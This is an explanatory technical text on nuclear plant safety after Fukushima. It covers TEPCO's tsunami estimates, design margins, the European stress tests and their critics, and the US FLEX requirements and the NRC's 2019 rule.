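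That result was only 0.2 metres above the 2011 flood level, but the close match was partly luck. The actual earthquake was much stronger than the one TEPCO had modelled, and waves from different parts of the fault reached Fukushima Daiichi almost together and reinforced one another. At Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO plant about 10 kilometres away, the waves did not coincide, and the tsunami was 9.1 metres high.

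TEPCO had also tried a probabilistic method and presented the results at a conference in July 2006. It estimated that a tsunami would exceed 10 metres at Fukushima Daiichi between once in 100,000 years and once in a million years. TEPCO described the study as a test of a method still under development and didn't treat the estimate as the actual frequency.

If a regulator had accepted those figures and applied WENRA's limit of 10⁻⁴ a year, the design basis would not have had to include a wave higher than 10 metres. Even at the higher of the two frequencies, the chance of such a wave within 40 years was about 1 in 2,500.

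TEPCO's estimates of the tsunami frequency were probably far too low. The IAEA describes the flood levels of the 869 tsunami as similar to those of 2011. Two such events in about 1,150 years would suggest a frequency of around 10⁻³ a year, a hundred times TEPCO's higher figure. But two events are little evidence, and TEPCO's trial calculation for the 869 tsunami gave a height of less than 10 metres at the plant.

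### What TEPCO and the regulator did with the results

TEPCO raised its seawater pumps in response to the estimates from the standard method, although the IAEA could not establish whether the company had raised the whole pumps or only their motors. TEPCO took no interim measures against the higher waves in the trial calculations. In 2009 Japan's electric utilities asked the Society of Civil Engineers to review the tsunami sources, and in August 2010 TEPCO set up an internal working group to study protective measures.

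TEPCO gave several reasons for waiting. No magnitude 8 earthquake was on record off Fukushima, the whole industry had agreed on the standard method, and scientists in Japan did not consider a magnitude 9 earthquake in the trench credible. The government's Central Disaster Management Council had also discussed the 2002 opinion and decided in 2007 not to plan for such an earthquake off Fukushima. TEPCO had looked for deposits from the 869 tsunami in five boreholes near its two plants. It found them in the two northern holes but not in the three southern ones, and wanted more data.

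The regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, knew that TEPCO had made new estimates using the standard method, but it neither requested nor formally reviewed them. In 2006 it asked all operators to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines. By the end of 2010 it had received reports on three of the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, but these did not cover tsunamis, which TEPCO planned to assess by 2016. The licensed design height for tsunamis was still 3.1 metres, as it had been in 1966.

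The lack of a large earthquake on record was a weak reason to wait. The earthquake records used to check the site went back about 400 years, too short to rule out an event that happens once in 1,000 years, which has a 67% chance of not occurring in a 400-year period. The IAEA also points out that earthquakes of magnitude 9.5 and 9.2 struck Chile and Alaska in the 1960s, on the same Pacific belt as Japan. TEPCO had based its original design height on the Chilean earthquake but did not assume that one of similar size could happen off Japan.

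*The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) argues that the danger could have been foreseen. Synolakis has called the magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in 2010 the last chance to avoid the accident. TEPCO didn't need an exact prediction to move a generator or seal a basement, though it can reasonably reply that nobody had predicted the 2011 earthquake itself.

Two other operators were better prepared. At the Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi, the original estimate of tsunami height in 1970 was only 2 to 3 metres, but the main buildings stand on ground 14.8 metres high. The 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 metres there. At Tokai Daini, the operator raised its 2002 estimate from 4.9 to 5.7 metres after Ibaraki Prefecture published a tsunami scenario in 2007, and decided to build a 7-metre wall around its seawater pumps. The wave reached 5.4 metres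 there. The running reactors at both plants shut down safely.

### Adding a margin instead of a frequency

After Fukushima, the IAEA required designers to provide an adequate margin to protect the equipment ultimately needed to prevent an early or large release if a natural hazard exceeds the design level. In its 2024 guide, the IAEA acknowledges that the frequency of a natural hazard cannot always be estimated with enough confidence. In such cases, it recommends that designers define the more severe level by adding a margin to the design level, "rather than trying to associate levels with frequencies". The designer then works out what would happen to the plant at that higher level.

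The margin can be a difference or a ratio. The European Utility Requirements of 1998 use a ratio, checking a plant against an earthquake 1.4 times as strong as the design level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a factor of 1.67 and asks for high confidence that the plant is unlikely to fail at that level.

A factor that is large enough for earthquakes may be too small for floods. The highest acceleration recorded at Unit 2 of Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 was about 26% above the reassessed design value for the same direction, so a factor of 1.4 would have covered it. Applying that factor to TEPCO's last tsunami estimate of 6.1 metres gives 8.5 metres, and a factor of 1.67 gives 10.2 metres, but the actual wave was 13.1 metres high.

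Floods also have a sharper cliff edge than earthquakes. Buildings designed for strong shaking usually survive somewhat stronger shaking, but water that rises just above a doorstep can flood a basement full of switchgear. The IAEA therefore prefers a "dry site", where everything important to safety stands above the design flood, and says many countries prefer this to relying on sea walls. Fukushima Daiichi stopped being a dry site when the flood estimates rose above the level of its pumps.

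WENRA notes that multiplying a design value by a ratio works only for some hazards. Raising a design air temperature of 40 °C by a factor of 1.4 gives 56 °C, but the same calculation in Fahrenheit gives about 63 °C. For temperatures, a designer has to add a fixed number of degrees instead.

### Where to stop

The main objection to a margin without a frequency is that it has no obvious stopping point. If the design flood is 6 metres, a regulator could ask for protection against 9, 15 or 30 metres, and the method gives no way to decide which is enough. Protection may also vary greatly between plants. The IAEA cites studies from the 1990s of earthquake levels that designers had set without using frequencies. On average, earthquakes would exceed these levels once in 1,000 years at some sites and once in 100,000 years at others.

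France's approach to setting design levels is still disputed. According to a report by the Umweltbundesamt, Austria's environment agency, French rules on natural hazards are not fully in line with WENRA's, partly because France set its design earthquakes deterministically, while WENRA requires a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year. If the frequency can't be calculated reliably, WENRA allows a designer to choose an event by other means, provided that it gives "an equivalent level of safety", but this is hard to show without a reliable frequency for comparison.

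Another possible stopping point is the worst event that could happen. For a forest fire, the designer can assume that the whole surrounding forest burns. For most natural hazards the limit is less clear, and WENRA suggests asking several experts for the most severe credible event. Experts can be wrong about this too, as they were about the Japan Trench. WENRA also warns that if the event is extreme enough, the operator may conclude that no improvement is reasonably practicable.

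The test of reasonable practicability can itself limit how much protection is required, but the limit again depends on frequency. Suppose a flood would cause a $100 billion accident at a plant with 30 years left to run, and a protective measure would prevent it completely. Without discounting, the measure is worth $3 billion if the flood's frequency is 10⁻³ a year, but only $3 million if it is 10⁻⁶. Watertight doors costing $2 million are worth installing at either frequency, but a $500 million sea wall is worth building only above about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ a year. An operator could install the doors while scientists still disagree about the frequency, but would need at least a rough estimate to decide on the wall.

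## Testing a plant beyond its design basis: the European stress tests

In the spring of 2011, European regulators required nuclear plant operators to carry out what they called stress tests. Each operator had to analyse increasingly severe earthquakes and floods until it found the level at which its plant would lose an essential function. Whatever the result, it then had to assume that the plant had lost power and cooling, and work out how long the fuel would last. The tests let regulators put off deciding how large a margin to require beyond the design level.

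### The method step by step

The method first appeared in a draft, WENRA's *“Stress tests” specifications* (2011). Operators had to assume that the plant's defences fail one after another, "irrespective of the probability of this loss". They also had to assume that the event strikes every reactor and storage pool on the site at once, in the least favourable condition that the plant's rules allow, and that it may have damaged the surrounding area. The operator then worked through these steps:

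1. State the earthquake and flood in the design basis, explain the choice, and check that the plant still complies.
2. Raise the earthquake or flood until severe fuel damage becomes unavoidable. For a flood, record which buildings and equipment the water reaches first.
3. Whatever the result, take away the electricity: the grid, then the ordinary backup generators, then any other source.
4. Take away the ultimate heat sink, then any alternative, such as a lake. Then take away the main heat sink and the power together.
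5. Assume that the core loses its cooling, and list what would still protect the containment and the fuel in the storage pool.

At each step the operator had to report any cliff edge, the time left before fuel damage, and any change that would move the cliff edge further away.

Suppose a plant has a design flood of 5 metres. At 5.4 metres, the water stops the seawater pumps, and the plant has to rely on tanks that last three days. At 6 metres, it runs over a doorstep into the room that holds the switchgear and batteries, and staff have about two hours to respond. The drop from three days to two hours over 60 centimetres of water is a cliff edge. The operator can raise the doorstep or move the batteries before anyone has agreed how often a 6-metre flood occurs.

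In a PSA, analysts estimate how often a blackout would end in a core melt, as in the event tree shown earlier, whereas in a stress test they assume the blackout and work out how many hours the batteries would last. TEPCO's trial of a probabilistic method had made a wave higher than 10 metres look extremely rare. If its engineers had instead raised the assumed water level step by step, they would have found that a flood just above 10 metres, however rare, could reach the generators, switchgear and batteries of several reactors at once.

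### From the European Council to the peer review

On 24 and 25 March 2011, the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of government, asked for a review of all EU nuclear plants. WENRA's members had decided a few days earlier to write a technical definition of such a review. They sent their draft on 21 April to the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), to which the European Commission also belongs.

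One dispute was whether operators should have to consider terrorist attacks. World Nuclear News' *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'* reports that the regulators refused to require this. According to ASN, the regulators agreed the specifications on 12 and 13 May, but the signing had to wait until 25 May, when the Commission had accepted their position. A separate group of government experts dealt with security. In Belgium, however, FANC's *“Belgian Stress tests” specifications* (2011) required operators to include terrorist attacks and other man-made events.

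| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2011 | Operators submit their final assessments to their regulators |
| 31 December 2011 | Regulators submit national reports |
| January 2012 | Reviewers read the reports and send more than 2,000 written questions |
| 5–17 February 2012 | Three teams question every country in Luxembourg, on natural hazards, loss of safety systems and severe accidents |
| March 2012 | Teams of eight spend three or four days in each country and visit one plant there |
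| 26 April 2012 | ENSREG and the Commission endorse the result |

Operators had only a few months, so they could use existing studies and engineering judgement. France started earlier than most. On 5 May, ASN (2011) ordered French operators to report by 15 September, with a timetable for further studies of any weak points. The French tests covered not only power plants but nearly all of the country's 150 nuclear installations, including the fuel reprocessing plant at La Hague (European Commission, 2011).

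The peer review covered more than 140 reactors in 17 countries: the 15 EU states with nuclear plants, Switzerland and Ukraine. ENSREG and the European Commission's *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012) reports 80 reviewers from 24 nations. Nobody could review their own country. A national regulator could comment on the draft about its plants, but the visiting team had the final say. Germany's environment ministry (Bundesumweltministerium) estimates in *The European stress tests* that the tests took more than 500 person-years of work in total.

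### Time left before fuel damage

The clearest results came from the assumed blackouts. The Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012) gives the following times for a plant that has lost all AC power and whose staff take no countermeasures.

| Fuel | Time before it overheats or the water no longer covers it |
|---|---|
| Some designs of boiling water reactor | 30–40 minutes |
| Large pressurised water reactor at power | About 1–4 hours |
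| Pressurised water reactor, open for refuelling a few days after shutdown | 1–3 hours |
| Small pressurised water reactor | About 10 hours |
| British advanced gas-cooled reactor | More than 10 hours |
| Storage pool holding a whole core just unloaded | 7–9 hours |
| Separate store for old, cooler fuel | Several days |

The times given for the reactors end when the fuel exceeds its safe temperature limit and the cladding may begin to fail, which happens before the core melts. The reviewers warned against ranking plants by these figures, because some operators had made more pessimistic assumptions than others, and the real times could be considerably longer.

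The time for the storage pool is much shorter than the nearly two days in the earlier rough calculation. Pools can hold less water than that calculation assumed, and the fuel is in danger as soon as the water drops to the top of the fuel, long before the pool is empty.

A reactor that has been shut down for days is no safer than a large one at full power. During some maintenance work, operators drain the cooling circuit until the water is only halfway up the main pipes, leaving very little above the core to boil off. The reviewers recommended that regulators have operators spend as little time as possible in this state.

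A blackout was the limiting scenario in most cases. Losing only the heat sink was less urgent because a plant with electricity can usually move heat elsewhere for a while.

Several other time limits apply at the same time. Batteries were typically designed to last one to three hours, although some plants found in tests that theirs lasted six to nine, and a few could extend this to 20 by switching off less important equipment. The seals on the main circulation pumps need cooling, and if they fail, the reactor leaks water. Most seals would last several hours without cooling, and some would last 24.

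These times matter only in comparison with how long the crew needs. Suppose that a large pressurised water reactor has three hours before its fuel overheats and two hours of battery life. The crew needs an hour to clear debris from the road and an hour and a half to tow a generator into place and connect it. They would finish half an hour before the fuel overheated, but would have no instruments for the last half hour of the work. A second set of batteries might then do more good than a generator that can be connected faster.

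Countermeasures made the times much longer. A pressurised water reactor with diesel-driven pumps to feed its steam generators could last more than 72 hours, and eight to ten days if it could also use its fire-fighting pumps. ENSREG had not asked operators to look beyond 72 hours.

### Weak points in the plans

Going through a blackout hour by hour also exposed practical faults that a failure probability can hide. Some valves close automatically when they lose power because that is the safe position in most accidents, but in a blackout a closed valve could block the only path for cooling water. At some plants, electric turnstiles or door locks might keep staff from reaching valves that they could have turned by hand. A site could have a week's supply of diesel fuel but no way to pump it to the generators.

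Some plants kept their fire engines and mobile pumps in ordinary fire stations that could collapse in an earthquake. Emergency plans had generally assumed an accident at only one reactor at a time, so the plans for each reactor relied on the same staff and equipment. Most guidelines for severe accidents applied only to a reactor at full power. No country had studied what would happen if the fuel in a storage pool melted.

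An operator can correct many of these faults cheaply, for instance by moving a fire engine or rewriting a procedure. The peer reviewers noted that small steps such as securing fuel supplies and planning which battery loads to switch off could make a considerable difference.

### The margins that most countries did not measure

The results for earthquakes and floods were much weaker. Operators were supposed to find the severity at which their plants would fail, and most did not. For earthquakes, nearly half of the countries used neither a seismic margin assessment nor a seismic PSA, the two established methods, and instead cited general reasons to expect a margin. Only a few raised the assumed flood level step by step, as ENSREG had asked. For extreme weather, the reviewers found that even the design basis was often unclear.

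Many countries said they had not studied a higher flood because it was extremely unlikely, although the stress-test method required them to disregard likelihood. The reviewers accepted this argument only where the local geography made such a flood practically impossible, and recommended that the other countries study one.

The Stress Test Peer Review Board suggested that operators had run out of time and lacked an agreed method. The earthquake half of the test also requires more information than the blackout half. An engineer can study a blackout by assuming that the generators have stopped, but finding the earthquake that would stop them requires knowing how strongly each cabinet is bolted down and how much shaking its contents can take. Few regulators had ever required such an earthquake study.

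The gap also makes the blackout results less useful. An operator's plan to connect a mobile pump within two hours works only if the pump, its shed and the connection point have survived whatever caused the blackout, and without a study of the margins, nobody knows whether they would.

The Board made four recommendations for Europe as a whole:

- WENRA should write guidance on assessing natural hazards, margins beyond the design basis and cliff edges.
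- Regulators should have plants reassess natural hazards at least every ten years.
- Countries should urgently carry out the measures already known to protect the containment: lowering the reactor's pressure, preventing hydrogen explosions and preventing excess pressure in the building.
- Countries should add measures to prevent accidents caused by extreme natural hazards and to limit their consequences.

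The Board also wanted every plant reviewed against the minimum hazard levels in WENRA's current reference levels. It warned regulators against leaving severe accident scenarios out of their plans because of low risk estimates, especially where the consequences would be very high.

### The hardened core and other new equipment

More than a third of European plants had by then adopted what the reviewers called a "hardened core". This is a small set of equipment, with trained staff and procedures, meant to maintain the basic safety functions in conditions much worse than the design basis. It might consist of a bunker with its own diesel generator, fuel, pump, water supply and instruments, all separate from the plant's other safety systems. Many reviewers thought the idea needed more study before Europe adopted it as a standard, partly because nobody had settled how severe an event the equipment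 should survive.

France took the idea furthest. In 2012 ASN ordered EDF to define a hardened core for each plant, and in 2014 it set the earthquake that new hardened equipment must withstand. The shaking must be at least 50% stronger than in the plant's existing safety earthquake and at least as strong as the shaking expected once in 20,000 years. Even if the frequency of strong shaking is underestimated, the required level cannot fall below the fixed margin. This is a reasonable way to avoid choosing between a margin and a frequency, although the 50% figure is itself a judgement.

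EDF has since given every operating reactor an additional diesel generator in its own protected building. It has also set up a rapid response force that can bring pumps, generators and crews to any French plant within 24 hours.

Other operators relied more on mobile pumps and generators, as American plants did. Mobile equipment is quick to buy and can serve several purposes, but workers have to fetch and connect it, perhaps in the dark and among wreckage. The reviewers therefore wanted connection points fitted in advance, regular drills, and storage that would survive the same earthquake or flood. A fixed bunker takes years to build, but it needs fewer people and less time to use, which matters a great deal at a reactor where operators have only 30 minutes to act.

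Operators also worked on the containment. Some plants had passive hydrogen recombiners sized only for design-basis accidents, and others relied on electric igniters that would not work in a blackout. The reviewers preferred larger passive recombiners. Many plants already had filtered vents, which let operators relieve pressure while trapping much of the radioactive material. Doel in Belgium and Temelín in Czechia had none, and the filtered vents at French pressurised water reactors were not qualified for earthquakes, according to Wenisch and Becker's study for Greenpeace, *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants* (2012).

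### What remained unfinished

Each country published an action plan at the end of 2012, and regulators compared progress at workshops in 2013 and 2015. According to the Bundesumweltministerium, many countries reported at the second workshop that they had finished or would finish in 2016, while a few did not expect to have some measures in place at their plants until 2020. ENSREG still tracks the plans through status reports, which countries usually update every two years.

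EDF left the larger parts of the French hardened core, such as another way to remove heat from the containment and a means of cooling molten fuel beneath the vessel, to the ten-yearly safety reviews of its reactors. It does these reviews one reactor at a time and will continue them into the 2030s, so in 2026, 15 years after the accident, part of the French programme was still to come.

The stress tests can help to estimate the risk of such a delay. If a permanent system takes ten years to install, the reactor depends in the meantime on mobile equipment and on a crew that can connect it before the plant reaches the cliff edge. Regulators can justify this more easily when the crew has many hours than when it has one.

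### What the critics said was missing

Wenisch and Becker reviewed the stress test results for 12 sites, whose 30 reactors were 28 years old on average. They objected that operators had assumed all structures and systems were in place and free of faults. The tests did not cover ageing pipes, outdated designs, weak safety management or plane crashes, although some reactor buildings might not withstand a crash by even a light aircraft.

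Wenisch and Becker also found that operators had tested accidents under ideal conditions. The Czech report examined a blackout on the assumption that no earthquake, fire or flood had happened shortly before or after it, although an earthquake and flood caused the blackout at Fukushima. They added that 72 hours might not be enough if the disaster had also cut the roads. They also found that the reviewers had given credit for improvements planned over the next decade instead of judging how safe the plants were at the time.

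Greenpeace (2012) criticised the tests for leaving out evacuation and other emergency measures outside the plant, and for leaving security issues to a closed group. At a public meeting in January 2012, participants questioned whether the peer review was independent, because most of the reviewers were regulators.

The regulators had answers to much of this criticism. They had limited the tests to the issues raised by Fukushima, and WENRA explained that national authorities had considered other safety issues in separate reviews. Regulators also checked the operators' work. In Britain, for example, some findings in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *National Final Report on European Council “Stress Tests” for UK Nuclear Power* (2011) went beyond those of the operators. The Stress Test Peer Review Board admitted that the schedule was deliberately short and that the tests could not replace detailed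 national supervision. It agreed that emergency planning outside the plants needed attention.

On plane crashes, ENSREG and the European Commission replied that the test results were useful whatever had caused the loss of power or cooling. The results do apply to a crash that destroys the generators, but not to one that breaks open the reactor building, because the tests did not examine a direct impact.

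Inspectors found flaws in the Doel 3 reactor vessel in June 2012, two months after the peer review ended. Every cooling time for that plant had assumed a sound vessel, and some emergency measures would have sent cold water into it. The critics who had raised ageing and hidden faults were right that a stress test does not reveal such flaws. But inspectors found these flaws during the ordinary supervision that the regulators said they relied on, and a better stress test would not have replaced that supervision.

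### A test that no plant could fail

The draft contained no pass mark, and Greens/EFA (2011) complained that the specifications did not define the "robustness" operators were to assess. WENRA had let each country decide how to respond to the results. So a plant with 30 minutes before fuel damage and a plant with 10 hours both completed the test, and a country that had not studied higher floods received a recommendation to consider doing so.

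The lack of criteria also made later disputes hard to settle. In October 2012 the European Commission published its own conclusions without coordinating them with the regulators, and criticised German plants for lacking severe accident manuals. The German environment ministry replied that every German plant had had such manuals for many years, and that only some additional instructions still had to be written.

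Having no pass mark had advantages. The regulators agreed on a method within about two months, which they could hardly have done if the method had also decided which plants had to close. Operators probably had less reason to hide a weakness, since they would not automatically lose their licence for reporting one. They also had a reason to look for improvements beyond any minimum, and almost every country produced a list of them.

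ENSREG could not set a common pass mark for earthquakes and floods in 2011 because countries calculated those hazards differently, but it could have set a minimum time for plants to cope without outside help. Belgium had already told its operators to assume that no light equipment would reach the site for 24 hours and no heavy equipment for 72. ENSREG could have required every plant to keep its fuel cool for the first 24 hours with what it had on site, and asked regulators to name those that could not. The regulators would then have had to decide openly whether such a plant could keep running while its operator bought the missing equipment.

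## Preparing for the loss of all power and cooling: FLEX in the United States

In March 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered American operators to prepare for the kind of blackout that the European stress tests had asked operators to analyse. Every operator had to assume that its site had lost all alternating current and its normal access to the ultimate heat sink, and still be able to keep the fuel cool. The industry's response, called FLEX (from "diverse and flexible coping strategies"), relies heavily on portable pumps and generators.

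### From a fixed time to an open-ended blackout

Since 1988 the NRC had already required each American plant to withstand a station blackout for a specified time, which depended on the reliability of its grid connection and diesel generators. For most plants this was four or eight hours. The rule assumed that power would return within that time, but at Fukushima Daiichi outside power took nine days to reach Units 1 and 2.

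In July 2011, a task force of senior NRC staff reported that it saw no imminent risk in letting American plants run, but it recommended explicit requirements for events beyond the design basis, according to the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019). It proposed that every plant be able to cope with a blackout for at least 8 hours at first, and for 72 hours with extra equipment, before outside help arrived.

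The Commission chose a more open-ended requirement in Order EA-12-049, issued on 12 March 2012. Plants must be able to manage indefinitely without their installed sources of alternating current. The operator doesn't have to work out how an earthquake or storm could cause the loss, or how often. The plan has to work for every reactor and storage pool on the site at once, including reactors that are shut down.

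FLEX is a deterministic backstop, a capability that a regulator requires regardless of the estimated probability of the event it is for. Under a similar requirement, TEPCO could not have justified going without portable generators by citing its very low estimate of the tsunami frequency.

"Normal access" to the heat sink usually means the pumps that bring in water from the sea or river. Under the order, plants must assume that these pumps are lost but the water is still there, so a crew can draw from it with a portable pump. Some newer reactors, such as the AP1000s at Vogtle in Georgia, use the surrounding air as their ultimate heat sink, so they can't lose access to it in the same way. For these passive designs, the operator assumes the loss of the normal heat sink instead.

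On the same day, the NRC ordered operators to install reliable water-level instruments in their storage pools. It also wrote to all operators, asking them to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with modern methods. Seven years later, the main dispute was whether plants had to protect their FLEX equipment against the new hazard levels.

### Three phases and a spare set

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote NEI 12-06, a guide to meeting the order, and the NRC endorsed it in August 2012. The guide follows the three phases that the order set out.

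| Phase | Equipment | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Already installed in the plant | A steam-driven pump cools the core, and batteries power its controls and the instruments |
| 2 | Portable, kept on the site | A diesel generator recharges the batteries, and a diesel pump refills the water tanks |
| 3 | Brought from outside | Larger generators and pumps keep the plant cool until crews restore permanent systems |

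For phase 3, the industry set up two regional centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, each with several complete sets of equipment. They are meant to deliver a set to any American plant within 24 hours of a call.

Under the guide, each site should keep one set of portable equipment per reactor and one spare set. Suppose a site has two reactors that each need one generator, and a portable generator fails one time in ten. With two generators, at least one reactor goes without power 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). With a third, this drops to 2.8%. But if stale diesel fuel or some other shared fault also disables all three generators one time in 50, the figure rises to about 4.7%. A fourth generator from the same shed would do little to protect against the shared fault.

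An operator can store the equipment in a building strong enough to withstand the plant's design-basis earthquake, wind and flood. For tornadoes, it can instead divide sets of equipment among separate buildings, far enough apart that one tornado is unlikely to hit them all. Either way, enough sets for every reactor must survive.

Crews also need somewhere to connect the equipment. The guide calls for a main and an alternative connection point, in case a blocked doorway cuts off one of them. At Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi, crews had no such connections ready and took about a day to lay a temporary power supply.

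Under NEI 12-06, planners may also assume that anything inside a robust building survives, including batteries, switchgear and water tanks. A robust building is one that can withstand the plant's design-basis hazards. The order applies regardless of what causes the blackout, but a plan that follows the guide may fail if the cause is a flood like the one at Fukushima Daiichi, which reached batteries as well as generators. To reduce this weakness, the guide calls for preparations to run the steam-driven pump by hand and to read essential instruments with portable meters.

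### Comparing the hours available with the hours needed

Every operator had to send the NRC a plan listing the tasks, the deadline for each and the time its crew would need. The example here has the same structure, but its numbers are invented.

Battery life usually sets the earliest deadline. Suppose a battery can supply 400 amps for four hours, or 1,600 amp-hours. If the crew cuts the load to 150 amps after one hour by switching off less important equipment, the remaining 1,200 amp-hours last eight more hours, so the battery runs flat nine hours into the blackout.

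The water tank sets another deadline. A reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat gives off about 20 megawatts on average over the first 12 hours after shutdown. That heat boils away roughly 29 tonnes of water an hour, so a 400-tonne tank lasts about 14 hours.

| Task | Deadline (hours into the blackout) | Crew finishes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect a generator to the battery chargers | 9 | 6 | 3 |
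| Refill the tank that supplies the steam-driven pump | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Pump water containing boron into the reactor | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Add water to the storage pool | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Connect a large generator from a regional centre | 48 | 30 | 18 |

The crew can connect the generator by hour 6 only if the shift supervisor decides at hour 1 that the power isn't coming back. After that, the crew needs two hours to clear debris, one to tow the generator into place and two to connect and start it.

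If the supervisor waits until hour 2, hoping for the grid to return, the crew finishes at hour 7. The battery also carries its full load for an extra hour, so it runs out after 7 hours and 20 minutes instead of 9 hours. The one-hour delay cuts the margin from three hours to 20 minutes. For this reason, procedures usually call for operators to declare an extended blackout within about an hour, before they can know how long it will last.

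The number of staff on site is also a limit. If the same crew needs two more hours to connect a generator at a second reactor, that reactor gets power at hour 8, an hour before its batteries run flat. Spending an hour removing a fallen tree would use up that margin. The industry's staffing guidance assumes that nobody can reach the site for the first six hours, so planners can count on only the staff of an ordinary night shift.

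### The first hours

None of this helps if the steam-driven pump fails at the start. The crew in the example needs six hours to connect a generator, while in the stress tests a large pressurised water reactor with no cooling had at most about four hours.

In the first section's event tree, the steam-driven pump failed in 5% of blackouts, which gave a core melt frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Suppose that half of those failures happen in the first hours, too soon for portable equipment to help, and that FLEX prevents nine out of ten of the others. The failure probability then falls from 5% to 2.75%, and the core melt frequency to 2.75 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Even portable equipment that always worked could only halve the original frequency.

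The IAEA's 2024 guide on design extension conditions, which mainly addresses new plants, puts more weight on this period. It recommends that designers work out the coping time (how long the installed equipment can keep the plant safe by itself) and compare it with the time staff need to bring in and connect portable equipment. It favours permanently installed equipment for the first hours and treats portable equipment as an option for the longer term or for conditions worse than those the plant was designed for.

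An American operator could also have met the order with fixed equipment like EDF's protected diesel generators, but the NRC wanted full compliance by the end of 2016, which left little time to build it. Portable equipment was sensible for plants that already had a reliable steam-driven pump and several hours of battery life, but it is less suitable for plants with little time to spare, because it depends on people working outdoors after a disaster.

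### Evidence that it would work

By the end of 2016, operating plants had made most of the post-Fukushima improvements, and NRC staff inspected what operators had installed. No American plant has since had the kind of blackout that FLEX is for. The closest case was at Duane Arnold in Iowa in August 2020, when a severe windstorm cut the plant off from the grid. Its permanent diesel generators supplied the plant for about a day, so the crew never depended on portable equipment alone.

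The evidence therefore comes mainly from tests and drills. By the rule used earlier for reactor vessels, a type of generator must start about 300 times in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 100 starts. Thirty successful starts in a row show only that it fails less than about once in ten. Routine tests have suggested that portable generators fail more often than permanently installed ones, which is plausible because manufacturers don't build them to the same standards.

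Starting the generator is also only one step in the plan. Drills can show that a crew can tow it, lay the cables and connect them within the time allowed, but they usually take place in daylight, on a clear road, with a crew that expected the exercise. Someone judging a plant's FLEX plan should ask for the measured times, the conditions in which the crew achieved them, and the margin left if everything takes 50% longer. In the example, the generator would then be ready at hour 8.5 instead of hour 6, half an hour before the deadline.

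Operators want to count FLEX in their probabilistic safety assessments, because a lower calculated risk can justify other changes, such as longer maintenance on a permanent generator. NEI proposed a method for this in 2016. NRC staff accepted part of it in 2017, but had reservations about the reliability data and about estimating human error in tasks such as hauling and connecting equipment. Their caution was reasonable, because a site that uses FLEX to justify keeping a diesel generator out of service for longer gives up some protection against ordinary blackouts and relies instead on equipment whose performance nobody has measured in a real blackout.

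### From orders to a rule

An order applies only to the companies that receive it, so the NRC set out to write the same requirements into its regulations. It published a proposal in November 2015 and received 20 sets of comments. The final rule took effect in September 2019, more than eight years after the accident. It is section 50.155 of the federal code's title on energy, and eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* gives its text. Each operator must have:

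- strategies to keep the core, the containment and the storage pool cool or intact after a natural disaster, starting from the loss of all alternating current and of normal access to the heat sink
- arrangements to obtain help from outside and use it for as long as necessary
- guidelines for losing a large area of the plant to fire or explosion, a requirement that dates from after the attacks of September 2001
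- portable or other equipment with enough capacity for the job, "reasonably protected" against natural hazards as severe as those in the plant's design basis
- training for the people who would do the work
- instruments that show the water level in the storage pool from a distance.

An operator may change how it meets these requirements without the NRC's approval, as long as it first shows that it will still meet them and keeps a record of the change.

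The requirements end in stages after a plant closes, depending on how much time the remaining fuel allows for a response. The operator can drop most of the remaining requirements once the used fuel has cooled enough that boiling alone can remove its heat, and the water would last until outside help arrived. The eCFR text gives no minimum number of hours, so the operator has to compare how long the water would last with how long help would take, and keep the analysis.

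The NRC estimated that the rule would cost about $110,000 a site, or $7.2 million in total, mostly for checking existing plans against the new text. The estimate excludes the cost of FLEX's pumps, generators, sheds and regional centres, because the NRC measured the rule against a baseline in which operators had already carried out the 2012 orders.

The legal basis was adequate protection of the public, which the NRC can require without having to weigh the cost. The Commission had used this basis for Order EA-12-049 in 2012, so it did not have to estimate how often a long blackout would happen. The final rule mostly repeated duties that operators already had, and the NRC concluded that nothing in it needed a new justification except the correction of one drafting error.

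### What the Commission took out in 2019

NRC staff had sent the Commission a stronger draft in December 2016. In January 2019, three of the five commissioners voted to remove several parts of it.

| Subject | Staff draft of 2016 | Final rule of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard level for protecting the equipment | The re-evaluated flood or earthquake, where it exceeds the design basis | The design basis |
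| Staffing and communications | Requirement | Guidance |
| Drills and exercises | Requirement | Guidance |
| Training | Detailed requirement | General requirement, with details in guidance |
| Fitting the new procedures together with existing ones | Requirement | Guidance |

The hazard level mattered because of the recalculations the NRC had requested in 2012. At most sites, the new methods gave a higher flood level than the design basis for at least one cause, such as intense local rain. NRC staff wanted the FLEX equipment to survive the new levels.

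*Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019) records the majority's reasons. The majority decided that the extra requirements were not necessary for adequate protection, because the 2012 orders already provided it and no new information had changed this. The extra requirements therefore had to bring a substantial increase in safety that justified their cost, and the majority found no basis for concluding that writing staffing, training and drills into the rule would do so.

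On hazards, the majority relied on the site-by-site process that the 2012 letters had started. Much of that work was complete, and NRC staff could still use it to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke a plant's licence. This approach has some merit, because a case-by-case decision can fit the problem better than a single rule. The higher flood might mean a few centimetres of rainwater in a yard for an hour at one site and river water in the turbine hall at another.

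The other two commissioners, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, opposed the changes. Baran objected that plants would have to prepare only for earlier hazard estimates, many of them decades old, even though operators had just calculated better ones at the NRC's request.

The American rule could have failed to protect portable generators at Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO's last estimate of the tsunami height by the standard method was 6.1 metres, and Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres high, so the rule would have allowed TEPCO to keep the generators in a shed beside the reactors. The flood rose to 15.5 metres, which would have put them under more than 5 metres of water. They would have survived on the natural ground behind the plant, at 30 metres or more.

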